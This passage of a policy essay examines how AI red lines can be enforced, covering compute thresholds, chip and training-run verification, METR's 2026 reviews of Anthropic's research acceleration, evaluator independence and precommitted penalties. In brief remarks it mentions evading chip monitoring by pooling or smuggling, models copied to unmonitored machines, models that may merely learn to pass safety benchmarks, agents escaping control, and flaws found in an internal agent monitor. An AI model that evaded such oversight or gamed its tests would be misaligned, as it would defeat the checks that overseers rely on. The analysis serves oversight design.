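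But compute is only an indirect sign of danger, and the relation between the two changes every year. Anthropic estimated in 2025 that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of 2.8 a year. At that rate, a model that needs 10²⁵ operations today would need about 1.3 × 10²⁴ two years later, well below the European threshold, with its abilities unchanged. Developers can also improve a model after its main training run, or let it spend more computation on each answer, which adds nothing to the training total. And a model trained on biological data may be dangerous even if it is smaller than a harmless one. Sara Hooker, a computer scientist, argued in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that such thresholds are likely to fail for reasons like these.

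Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), argue that regulators should use compute only as a first filter, to pick out the models that deserve scrutiny, and then rely on closer evaluation to decide what safeguards a model needs. This seems right. A filter needs only to catch most of the dangerous models without burdening too many developers of safe ones. If the compute threshold were itself the red line, regulators would have to keep lowering it to hold the danger constant, and every reduction would restart the argument about where it should be.

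Under the European law, a developer whose model is above the threshold can argue that the model does not pose the risk. The Commission can also designate models below the threshold as posing that risk, or change the threshold itself. The threshold may therefore change as often as Anthropic's wording has, but the Commission will make those changes rather than the companies bound by the threshold.

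## Verifiability: who can tell that the line was crossed

A precise limit is of little use if nobody can find out whether the target has crossed it. Verification, meaning checks by someone other than the target, can fail for three reasons. The crossing may be impossible to observe. The observer may depend on the party it is watching. Or the observer may be competent and independent, but the people who must act on its finding don't accept it. In the compliance model, each failure lowers the chance of punishment after a crossing.

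### Two treaties, with and without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, prohibits states from developing, producing or stockpiling germs and toxins as weapons. It has no inspectors. A government that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union, one of the convention's sponsors, had a veto.

After joining the Biological Weapons Convention, the Soviet Union built the largest germ weapons programme in history. At its height in the 1980s, tens of thousands of people worked on it. Much of the programme was run by Biopreparat, which posed as a civilian maker of drugs and vaccines. The disguise was effective because the convention allows work on dangerous germs for medicine and defence, so an illegal plant can have the same equipment as a legal one.

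In April 1979 anthrax killed at least 66 people in Sverdlovsk, a city with a military microbiology facility. Within a year the American government publicly raised the possibility of a leak. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists found this plausible, including Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had campaigned against biological weapons. In 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, the head of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain and described the Soviet biological weapons programme. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the military had caused the outbreak. Meselson then led a team to the city and found that most of the victims had been in a narrow strip downwind of the military site in April 1979. The American suspicion was right, but confirming it took more than ten years, a defector and a change of regime.

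The convention's members later spent six years negotiating a protocol that would have added visits to declared sites. The United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that the visits would not catch a determined cheat and would expose the secrets of its drug companies and its own defensive research.

In the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to give up all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. They exchanged lists of their missiles and bases, sent inspectors to check the lists, and watched each other destroy a total of 2,692 missiles by June 1991. Each side also stationed inspectors permanently outside one of the other's missile factories. The Americans chose the Soviet plant at Votkinsk because it still made a permitted long-range missile whose first stage closely resembled that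 of a banned one.

The right to inspect expired in 2001, as the treaty had specified, but the ban did not. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a prohibited cruise missile. By the American account, Russia flew it well beyond 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, which the treaty allowed for some weapons, and then a shorter distance from a mobile one. Each flight looked lawful by itself, but together they gave Russia a mobile missile of forbidden range. Russia said the missile could fly only 480 kilometres, and in January 2019 it showed the missile's canister to journalists and foreign officers. American officials stayed away, saying nobody can tell how far a missile flies by looking at it on the ground. NATO governments accepted the American finding, Russia never did, and the United States left the treaty that August.

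Inspections ensured that the listed missiles were destroyed, and for 13 years they gave each side good reason to believe that the other was not replacing them. They did not cover weapons that Russia developed after the inspections ended, and they gave nobody the power to make Russia stop. Inspections might not have saved the treaty anyway, because the United States also objected that China had never signed it and was free to build such missiles.

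Inspectors explain only part of the difference between the two treaties. The missile ban was always going to be easier to check, because missiles are large and come from a few factories, whereas germs grow in ordinary fermenters. AI chips resemble missiles in this respect, while AI research is closer to germs.

### Chips and training runs

Two papers from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute survey what outsiders could check. The institute's staff have also drafted a treaty to halt the development of superintelligence. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) examine how countries such as the United States and China could monitor each other, assuming that the cheater would be a well-resourced state.

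Advanced chips are the easiest thing to monitor because few companies make them. Inspectors could visit declared data centres, count the chips and install cameras to check that none leave. Governments could start this immediately if they let each other's inspectors in. A less intrusive method is to locate each chip by sending it signals from servers around the world, since the delay in its response limits how far it can be from each server. But a state that extracted the secret key with which the chip signs its responses could make it appear to be somewhere else, and the chips of 2024 were probably not secure enough to prevent this. A state could also smuggle chips away before inspectors count them. Scher and Thiergart therefore recommend tracking chips from the factory onwards and relying less on searches for hidden buildings.

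Once inspectors know where the chips are, they can check whether anyone is using them for a prohibited training run. In one method, which works like a financial audit, the operator keeps a record of what its chips did and the inspectors verify as much of it as they can. The operator then has to show that too few chip-hours remain unexplained to hide a violation. Suppose a site has 10,000 chips, each performing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. Over 30 days it has 7.2 million chip-hours. If the inspectors can account for 95% of them, 360,000 are left, enough for about 5 × 10²³ operations, or a twentieth of the EU's threshold of 10²⁵. The site could not have hidden a run of that size in a month, although twenty such sites could have done so by pooling their unexplained hours.

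Of the ways to evade monitoring, Scher and Thiergart worry most about pooling, or spreading a training run across distant sites. Developers are getting better at this, so inspectors may have to monitor fairly small sites, with perhaps 5,000 chips.

Inspectors could verify the operator's records by rerunning a sample of its work, but they would need a data centre that both countries trust with their secrets, and none exists. A cruder check may be easier to arrange. Chips must exchange huge amounts of data during training, while a finished model answering questions sends out only text. If the operator divides its chips into groups of, say, 128 and allows only a thin connection between the groups, the chips can still serve users but cannot efficiently train a large model together. This requires only small changes to existing equipment and no access to anyone's code, although inspectors must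 be able to see the cables. A more ambitious proposal would enclose each chip with a secure processor that checks its work and destroys the chip if someone tampers with it. Scher and Thiergart estimated in 2024 that engineers could design and test one version in under two years and fit it to existing chips.

### Tests, internal use and research

A country testing another's model needs to know that it has the right one, and neither side wants to reveal its secrets. Some chips already have a protected area that runs only code both parties have approved and keeps the data in it hidden from both. The same mechanism can confirm that the model under test is identical to the one in use, so a developer could not submit a weaker one. Simple versions of this mechanism were close to ready in 2024, though a capable state could probably break into the chips of that time. A secure test also needs good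 questions, and Scher and Thiergart warn that the science of testing models may be too immature to establish many of the properties that matter.

Use of a model inside a company is harder to observe than use by the public. A developer can use a new model for its own research months before releasing it, or without ever releasing it. An outsider would have to know about every running copy, and the developer could evade this by moving one copy to an unmonitored machine. Scher and Thiergart suggest securing the data centre so well that the model's files cannot leave, then monitoring everything that happens there. Good security against theft would therefore also help inspectors, but leading companies would have to achieve it first.

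Research leaves the fewest traces. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, cites an analysis of the new techniques behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two prominent open models of 2024. About half of those techniques came from experiments that needed less computing power than eight high-end chips provide, which is far too little for anyone to find. Scher also notes that having so few chips would limit what secret researchers could achieve, because many ideas that do well in small experiments fail in large ones. To learn which ideas will survive, a team must run bigger experiments, which inspectors have some chance of noticing.

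Scher lists 28 possible measures against forbidden research, roughly ranked by promise within each group. Whistleblowers rank first for secret projects. The American securities regulator pays informants 10–30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010, and an AI agreement could add asylum for the informant's family. The Soviet case supports this ranking, since Pasechnik revealed more than satellites had. Interviews with researchers, search warrants and sting operations rank lower. For known AI companies, the list includes automated review of all research code, advance registration of research plans, and resident auditors like those the Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept at every US nuclear power plant since 1978.

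Many of these measures have precedents, but a precedent that exists only on paper may be of little use. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, any member can demand a short-notice inspection anywhere in another member's territory, and that member cannot refuse, but no government has ever used this right. Automating research also makes some of the measures less useful. A government can interview human researchers and wait for one of them to defect, but it cannot do this with copies of a model running on hidden machines. However, it can search everything an AI system writes without the legal and moral objections that people would raise to having their own writing searched.

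Scher and Thiergart think that countries could probably verify many AI agreements even at short notice, although most of the technical methods need years of development. Countries can make up for the missing technology by allowing more intrusive inspections. A government that lets inspectors walk through its data centres doesn't need tamper-proof chips, but if it refuses, both it and its rivals have to wait for the technology.

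### Why a capability is harder to check than an object

Most of the limits that AI companies have set concern what a model can do, which is harder to check than the number of missiles or chips. Testers have to elicit an ability from the model, and the result depends on how they word the task, what tools they supply and how long they let the model work. If an attempt fails, the model may lack the ability, or the testers may have failed to elicit it.

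Developers keep improving a model after its main training run, so it can gain abilities after an inspection, and a certificate issued at the end of training may soon be out of date. A model's test score may also understate what it can do.

A simpler problem is that testers run out of hard tasks. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, measures an AI's time horizon. This is the length of task the AI completes half the time, measured in hours of skilled human work. In March 2026 METR tested an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos and estimated a horizon of at least 16 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 8.5 to 55 hours, according to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*. An estimate that imprecise would not settle many disputes over whether a model had crossed a red line. METR had new and harder tasks by November, but Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues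 (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, still found that the relevant abilities were getting harder to measure.

Developers have the same trouble with their own models. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff for its February 2026 report on automated research because its tests were no longer very informative. METR considered the survey weak evidence because the sample was small, the answer options were coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed that the risk was very low, partly because of its own tests and partly because nobody had reported the model automating an important field of research in the months since its release. It said it would probably have disagreed if it had relied on Anthropic's evidence alone.

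### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

The most thorough outside check of an AI company's threshold so far took place between 12 August and 29 October 2026. METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic for eleven weeks. It held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR accepted no payment except free use of Anthropic's models, mainly to analyse the data. Anthropic could turn down individual requests. METR relied on records and conversations and did not ask to try the unreleased models.

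Anthropic's public risk report in August put the speed-up from AI below the factor of 2 in its threshold. METR also read the private version, in which the company's central estimate was just under 2, as Brinsa (2026) recounts in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report, and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two".

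METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models in mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed their early-warning threshold. METR did not accuse Anthropic of making a false statement. The company's public sentence was compatible with its central estimate but left out its doubts, and only someone who had read the private version could tell that they were missing.

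Alongside the review, METR published its own estimate of the company's current pace. Most of the team judged that by October Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised by a multiple near 1.3 or 3.

The main public evidence is an index that combines many benchmark results into one score. METR compared how fast the scores of Anthropic's best models rose before and after October 2025, including unreleased models, which it dated from the day most employees could use them. Scores rose 1.9 times as fast after that month, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

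That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed its assumptions about how difficulty varies among the benchmark tasks, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well. When it added other developers' models, the estimate fell to 1.4. To explain this drop, METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or that Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are. An unusually slow period at Anthropic before late 2025 could also make the recent trend look steeper than it is.

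A measurement this imprecise cannot show whether a company is above or below 2. METR's reasonable estimates differ by a factor of more than two, while the gap between 1.97 and 2 is 1.5%. A regulator that punished every developer whose estimate exceeded 2 would sometimes punish one whose true figure was 1.7, and the compliance model shows how much such errors weaken deterrence.

A better rule would require safeguards whenever an outsider cannot rule out a crossing. METR's evidence clearly does not rule one out, since most of its intervals extend past 2, so the dispute over the exact figure would matter much less under this rule. The safeguards would sometimes come too early, but that matters less if the first response is an inspection, as with any early-warning test.

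### Was AI the cause?

Anthropic's threshold also requires that AI be a plausible cause of the speed-up, so a company that only bought more chips would not trigger it. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October, although other factors had probably mattered a great deal in late 2025. Anthropic's staff disagreed about the share. In informal polls, they said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their work. METR treated this number as very loose evidence, and a researcher who sets up an experiment 12 times faster may still wait just as long for the result.

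In Tadepalli (2026), *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, the 80% estimate comes in for criticism. Tadepalli argues that once AI made researchers faster, Anthropic had a strong incentive to give them more computing power for experiments, and that some of the credit therefore belongs to the chips. He uses a model in which progress is proportional to

labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

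where labour includes the work of AI systems. If labour doubles and compute stays the same, progress is 2^0.55, or about 1.46 times, as fast. If compute doubles too, progress is twice as fast. Labour alone thus provides 46% of the gain, which fits his conclusion that AI's share is below half. One could reply that the company bought the extra computing power because AI had made it worth having, so AI caused that part of the gain as well. Even full access to Anthropic's records would not settle this, because the disagreement is about what counts as a cause.

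Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and saw only the public version. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), she compares the result with the threshold's wording and concludes that Anthropic had already crossed it. Days later, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models.

### The evidence nobody else can see

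Under its agreement with Anthropic, METR controlled the methods and conclusions of its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic could remove any non-public information from what was published. METR could disclose that material had been removed and whether it mattered. The report states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress, forecasts, and details of the bottlenecks that might slow further acceleration. Anthropic said it wanted to protect "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Midway through the project, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety work and making models more capable.

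Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for Anthropic's scaling policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said that many of its conclusions matched his own, Brinsa reports. His defence of the redactions has some force, because information about how AI speeds up research also shows how to speed it up, so publishing it could hasten the process the threshold is meant to warn about. Redactions mattered little in METR's study, earlier in the year, of the danger of AI agents escaping control inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that, apart from exceptions noted in the text, none of the companies withheld anything important to its conclusions. Secrecy seems to interfere most with verifying red lines on automated research, where the evidence is also the most commercially valuable.

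As a result, readers have to trust METR's judgement, which METR admitted was not ideal, though some were willing to. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, takes METR to be implying that the hidden case is stronger than the public one, and accepts the redactions as necessary for having any assessment at all. But he also endorses the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic, which would let legislators read the full evidence without giving it to the company's competitors. Nuclear and banking regulators already handle secrets this way, with inspectors allowed to keep technical details confidential as long as the body with the power to act can see them.

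### Evaluators inside the companies

Anthropic made METR's work more permanent in October 2026, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team would have employee-like access. About a month earlier, the company had joined other developers in a White House accord that included a pledge to work with outside auditors. The six METR staff with this access work on Anthropic's premises with its equipment and can use many of its internal systems. Evaluators from SecureBio and Accenture work under narrower terms.

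OpenAI followed in mid-November with agreements covering METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, which it described in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The terms have improved quickly. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) covered another part of the August report under an older agreement that allowed Anthropic to block the whole review, although Anthropic did not remove anything.

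| Arrangement | Who appoints the evaluator | Who may redact | Who may publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's review of misalignment risk at Anthropic, under older terms | Anthropic | Anthropic, any part | METR, unless Anthropic vetoes it |
| METR's assessment of research speed at Anthropic, August to October 2026 | Anthropic | Anthropic, any non-public information | METR |
| METR as embedded evaluator at Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic, within narrow limits | METR, with no veto by Anthropic |
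| Four embedded assessors at OpenAI | OpenAI | OpenAI, confidential information | The assessors, though OpenAI can ask for a delay |

In every row the company chooses the evaluator, which is the main objection to the system. A company can prefer lenient evaluators, and an evaluator that wants to be invited back has a reason to be lenient. METR noted that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies. It also disclosed that a team member had discussed a job at Anthropic during this period, received an offer and declined it. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work.

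A field experiment in Gujarat, India, shows how unreliable audits can be when companies hire their own auditors. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan studied industrial plants that had to hire their own pollution auditors. In their 2013 paper *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, they report that auditors found only 7% of plants over the legal limit for particulates, when 59% actually were. Many of the false readings were just below the limit. For a randomly chosen half of the plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a common fund and had other engineers repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report a violating plant as compliant, and the plants reduced their pollution.

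The comparison with AI is inexact because Gujarat's auditors competed on price for routine work and risked little by filing a false report, whereas METR takes no fee and would lose much of its influence if it became known for leniency. Anthropic says its evaluators should neither own shares in the company nor depend on it financially. METR's conduct so far suggests that it is independent, since it contradicted Anthropic's public account in the company's most sensitive area two weeks before Anthropic's stock market debut. Bot Mutiny reports that embedded work at OpenAI also produced unwelcome findings. METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent three weeks inside the company and found weaknesses in the system that monitors its internal AI agents. OpenAI says it has fixed those that affected systems in use, but METR has not verified this.

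These replies show that one evaluator has resisted the pressure, but not that the next one will, or that a company would keep inviting an evaluator whose findings had stopped a product launch. AI companies or governments could copy the Gujarat reforms, which address this problem. Developers could pay into a common fund, and a public body could randomly assign evaluators to companies and send a second team to repeat some of the work. The shortage of qualified people is an obstacle. METR already works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, and a random draw among so few organisations would be fairly predictable.

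Evaluators with access and independence may still not know what to measure. Irene Solaiman, policy chief of the AI company Hugging Face, stressed that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Cotra says she thinks talk of auditing is premature while companies do not make standard claims that anyone could prove or disprove, and while nobody can tell whether a model that passes a safety benchmark has merely learned to pass it. She therefore wants companies to publish the evidence itself, so that many researchers can work out what a good standard would be.

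Her argument is strongest for questions that no accepted method can answer, such as whether a model would try to escape human control. It is weaker for simpler facts. An evaluator with access to a company's records can already establish how much compute a training run used, when staff began to use a new model, and whether the company's private estimates match its public ones. In August 2026, METR used existing methods to find that the two sets of estimates did not quite match.

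## Consequences fixed in advance

Even if everyone accepts a finding that the target crossed the red line, it has no effect on the target until someone acts on it. If the enforcer has not yet chosen a response, the target still has time to bargain its way out. A precommitted consequence is one that whoever drew the line chose before the crossing, so it takes effect unless someone makes the effort to stop it.

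*Rules Rather than Discretion*, a 1977 paper by the economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott, explains why sensible people fail to carry out threats that were sensible to make. Suppose a government wants nobody to build on a flood plain, so it announces that it will not protect any houses there. Developers foresee that once houses exist, flood defences will cost less than letting the houses flood. They build the houses, and the government builds the defences. The government would have done better if it had been unable to change its decision.

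The usual way to limit reconsideration is to reverse the default, so that punishment takes effect unless enough governments vote to stop it. Suppose ten governments must decide whether to punish a neighbour, five of them want to, and changing the default takes seven votes. If the default is to do nothing, the five in favour fall short and the neighbour goes unpunished. If the default is punishment, the five opposed fall short and it goes ahead, even though the governments want the same things as before.

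If each government is equally likely to favour or oppose punishment, and they decide independently, the seven votes needed to start a punishment will be there about 17% of the time. The four needed to protect an automatic punishment will be there about 83% of the time. With the earlier figures of a 0.5 chance of detection and a punishment of 400, making the punishment automatic raises the target's expected loss from crossing from about 34 to about 166, so a target that would gain 100 now complies. Real governments don't decide independently, and a powerful target may win over several at once, but it has to win over more of them to stop an automatic punishment than to block one that needs approval. Obama made inaction the default in 2013 when he asked Congress to approve a strike on Syria.

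Automatic punishment also increases the harm from mistaken accusations. Suppose inspectors wrongly accuse 5% of compliant targets. If seven votes are needed to punish, fewer than 1% of compliant targets will be punished, but if seven votes are needed to stop punishment, about 4% will be, nearly five times as many. Deterrence is still far stronger under the second rule, because it makes punishment more likely by the same factor for correct and mistaken accusations, and correct ones are more common. The enforcer must also punish some guilty targets when leniency would do more good, for instance during a recession. Drafters therefore tend to add an escape clause, which lets the party bound by a commitment set it aside in stated circumstances. The strength of the commitment then depends on who controls that clause.

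### Europe's 3% deficit limit

The Maastricht Treaty of 1992 required EU governments to avoid excessive deficits, and a protocol set the limit at 3% of GDP. The Stability and Growth Pact of 1997 added deadlines and sanctions. The EU's statistical office checks every government's figures each year. A euro country that persistently ignored instructions to cut its deficit could have to deposit up to 0.5% of GDP, which would become a fine if the deficit remained excessive. However, each step towards sanctions needed a qualified majority of finance ministers, a supermajority in which large countries had more votes.

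By 2003 France and Germany were both over the limit, although Germany had been the pact's leading advocate. The European Commission recommended moving both a step closer to sanctions. The treaty barred each country from voting on the final warning in its own case, but let it vote on the other's. On 25 November the recommendations failed to win the required majority of ministers, who then declared the procedure on hold.

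The Commission took the ministers to the European Court of Justice. In July 2004 the court annulled their declaration, because they had no power to replace the treaty's procedure with one of their own. But a vote that falls short produces no decision to strike down, so the court would not annul their failure to adopt the recommendations, and ministers could still lawfully do nothing under the pact.

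After the Greek debt crisis, the EU reversed the default for fining euro countries. Under a 2011 regulation, a fine recommended by the Commission takes effect unless a qualified majority of ministers rejects it within ten days. The normal fine was 0.2% of GDP. The first test came in July 2016, when ministers agreed that Spain and Portugal had not taken effective action to reduce their deficits. In 2015, Spain's deficit had been about 5% of GDP and Portugal's more than 4%. The Commission then had to recommend a fine for each country, which for Spain would have been about €2 billion.

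The Commission recommended fines of zero. The regulation let a country ask for a reduction, both countries did, and the Commission cited their economic difficulties and the reforms they had already made. In August the ministers let the zero fines stand. The new voting rule had worked as its drafters intended, but it had moved the discretion from the ministers to the Commission, which was no more eager to punish. Jean-Claude Juncker, the Commission's president, had answered "because it is France" when asked that May why the Commission had been lenient with that country.

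In the pact's first 25 years, no government paid a fine for running an excessive deficit. Spain paid about €19 million in 2015, but for misreporting one region's finances. France's deficit was above 3% of GDP in most years from 2002 to 2024. An escape clause relaxed the rules from 2020 to 2023 because of the pandemic and then the energy crisis. In July 2024, the EU opened new procedures against seven countries, including France and Italy.

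The limit still influenced budgets. In a 2018 working paper for the International Monetary Fund, Francesca Caselli and Philippe Wingender estimated what deficits would have looked like without it. They found that the limit moved more budgets close to 3%, with fewer large deficits but also fewer surpluses. Since no government paid a fine, the effect probably came from something else, such as embarrassment, pressure from other governments or fear of the bond market.

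In 2024 the EU cut the fine to at most 0.05% of GDP every six months, after the Commission argued that smaller sanctions would be easier to use. The change won't help if the Commission keeps recommending that the fine be set at zero.

### Closing banks before they fail

American bank regulators have less freedom to forgive. In the 1980s they let hundreds of insolvent savings institutions stay open, hoping they would recover. The owners had nothing left to lose, so many gambled with government-insured deposits, and the clean-up cost taxpayers more than $120 billion. Congress responded in 1991 with prompt corrective action. This system sorts banks into five tiers by their capital, the owners' money that absorbs losses before depositors or the insurance fund have to.

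| Tier | Total capital as a share of risk-weighted assets | Capital as a share of all assets | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well capitalised | At least 10% | At least 5% | No restrictions |
| Adequately capitalised | At least 8% | At least 4% | The bank needs a waiver to take deposits through brokers |
| Undercapitalised | Below 8% | Below 4% | The bank must submit a recovery plan and limit its growth |
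| Significantly undercapitalised | Below 6% | Below 3% | The regulator must go further, for example by making the bank sell shares or merge |
| Critically undercapitalised | No separate test | Tangible equity of 2% or less | The regulator must take the bank over within 90 days, unless it and the deposit insurer agree on a better course |

The rules also use two other capital ratios, and a bank that fails any one test drops a tier. Because the sanctions start mild and get stricter, a regulator does not have to choose between ignoring a problem and closing the bank. At the last stage, regulators must either close the bank or document why they are delaying.

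The 2008 financial crisis tested the system. In a 2011 review, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that every bank that went through prompt corrective action because its capital was low and then failed had caused a loss to the insurance fund. The mandatory steps came too late because capital is a lagging indicator. Suppose a bank reports loans worth 100 and debts of 92, leaving capital of 8. If borrowers are in trouble and the loans would sell for only 91, the bank is insolvent, but it can report a healthy ratio until it records the losses. The office recommended that regulators consider other triggers, since bad loans and weak management had often shown up well before capital fell.

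Silicon Valley Bank failed even faster. In March 2023 it was still in the top tier when customers tried to withdraw $42 billion in a single day. Rising interest rates had cut the value of its bonds, but accounting rules allowed it to leave most of those losses out of its capital.

A regulator can also alter the measurement. In May 2008 a senior federal official allowed IndyMac, a California lender, to count $18 million received that month as if it had arrived by the end of March. This kept IndyMac in the top tier on paper and let it avoid restrictions on brokered deposits. It failed in July, in one of the costliest collapses of the crisis. The Treasury's inspector general later exposed the backdating. An enforcer that cannot waive a consequence has a reason to distort the measurement instead, and the Commission might have done so if it had been unable to recommend zero.

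None of this makes the system a failure. A 2001 study by Raj Aggarwal and Kevin Jacques found that banks raised their capital after the law passed, including many that were already above the minimum. Banks were also recovering from a recession at the time, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the law. Still, reviews of failures never include banks that stay well clear of the lower tiers, so the reviews after 2008 understate what the rules achieved.

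The lag is the more worrying lesson for AI, because a rule that automatically suspends a model after a certain test result may take effect only once the developer has started using the model internally. An earlier trigger, such as the amount of compute a developer plans to use, would avoid this. To allow for false alarms, the first response could be as mild as requiring a recovery plan.

### The snapback of sanctions on Iran

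Any of the UN Security Council's five permanent members can normally veto sanctions. When six powers agreed in 2015 to lift sanctions on Iran in return for limits on its nuclear programme, Western governments feared that Russia or China would block their return. Under Security Council Resolution 2231, if a party to the deal reported a serious breach, the sanctions would return unless the Council passed a resolution to keep them lifted, which any permanent member could veto.

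Any country in the deal could notify the Council of "significant non-performance" by another. The Council then had 30 days to vote on a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted. If it adopted none, the old sanctions returned automatically. Any permanent member could therefore bring the sanctions back by vetoing the resolution, but none could use its veto to stop their return. The mechanism, known as snapback, was due to expire on 18 October 2025.

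The first attempt to use the snapback of UN sanctions on Iran failed. In August 2020 the United States, which had left the nuclear deal two years earlier, notified the Security Council that Iran was violating it. Nearly every other member replied that a country outside the deal had no right to give such notice, and the Council's president took no action. The snapback was automatic once a valid notice arrived, but governments could still dispute whether the notice was valid.

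Iran began exceeding the deal's limits in 2019, but Britain, France and Germany waited six years to use the snapback. It was their strongest threat, and they could use it only once. By 2025 it was about to expire, so they had to decide whether to use it. On 28 August they notified the Council and offered to postpone the sanctions if Iran readmitted inspectors, accounted for its enriched uranium and resumed talks with Washington. On 19 September a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted received only four of the 15 votes. A week later, a Russian and Chinese proposal to delay the matter for six months also received four. The sanctions returned at midnight GMT on 27–28 September.

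Russia, China and Iran refused to recognise them. They argued that the Europeans had broken their own obligations under the deal and skipped steps in its dispute-resolution procedure, so their notice was void. The Europeans replied that they had started that procedure in January 2020, and that Iran's uranium stock was more than 40 times the agreed limit. On 18 October the three objecting governments declared that Resolution 2231 had expired and that this ended the matter.

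The European case looks legally stronger than the American one in 2020, because the three European countries, unlike the United States, had never left the deal. But how much the sanctions achieve depends on who applies them. The EU and Britain quickly reinstated theirs. China, by far the largest buyer of Iranian oil, did not intend to comply with sanctions it considered void. Russia and China can also hinder the UN committee that supervises the sanctions, because it works by consensus.

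Snapback prevented a veto of the decision to punish, but it could not make anyone carry the decision out. The authority that closes an American bank controls the bank's premises and accounts, whereas the Security Council relies on its members to act, and some of them sympathised with the target.

### What AI laws punish

No law yet attaches an automatic consequence to a capability threshold. Three laws set penalties for developers of the most powerful models, but mostly for failing to disclose, assess or reduce risk.

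| Law | Highest penalty for frontier developers | Penalties available from | What a developer can pay for |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | $1 million per violation | January 2026 | Missing or false disclosures, unreported incidents, breaking its own published safety framework |
| New York's RAISE Act | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | January 2027 | Largely the same, with incidents to be reported within 72 hours |
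| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | August 2026 | Failing to assess and reduce systemic risks, to report serious incidents or to cooperate with the Commission |

California's law requires large developers to publish and follow a framework describing how they identify and reduce catastrophic risks. Only the state's attorney general can seek penalties. Developers must include their thresholds in the framework, but they choose those thresholds themselves and can change them if they publish the revised framework and their reasons within 30 days. A developer approaching its own red line can therefore break the framework and risk a penalty, or rewrite it and explain why.

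The law is also only as clear as the company's own wording, and where that is vague, a prosecutor would have to prove what the company meant. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its framework required for models with strong hacking abilities. OpenAI answered that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant those safeguards only for models that could also act on their own for long periods.

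The bill New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have prohibited releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $30 million for repeat violations. Before signing it that December, Governor Kathy Hochul secured an agreement to bring the law close to California's. The agreement removed the prohibition and cut the fines by 90%. California had similarly cut its maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million while its bill was before the legislature.

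A company with annual revenue of $20 billion takes in $1 million about every 26 minutes. In the compliance model, a $1 million fine would deter only violations worth less than that, even if punishment were certain, and releasing a leading model a few weeks early is worth far more. The total fine could be higher if the company committed several violations at once, and a public finding that it broke its own safety rules might hurt it more than the fine. The European maximum for the same company would be $600 million, which is large enough to matter to its board.

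The EU also comes closest to penalizing developers for the danger their models pose. A developer whose model poses systemic risk must reduce that risk, whatever its own policy says, and the Commission can demand that it restrict or withdraw the model. But the Act forbids no level of ability outright, and a code of practice that most leading developers have signed leaves them to define their own risk tiers. The Act is much firmer about uses. Anyone who runs a prohibited system, such as one for social scoring, faces fines of up to 7% of turnover or €35 million. Legislators seem more willing to punish a use of AI than an ability, probably because a use has an identifiable victim.

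### Orders and fines before Congress

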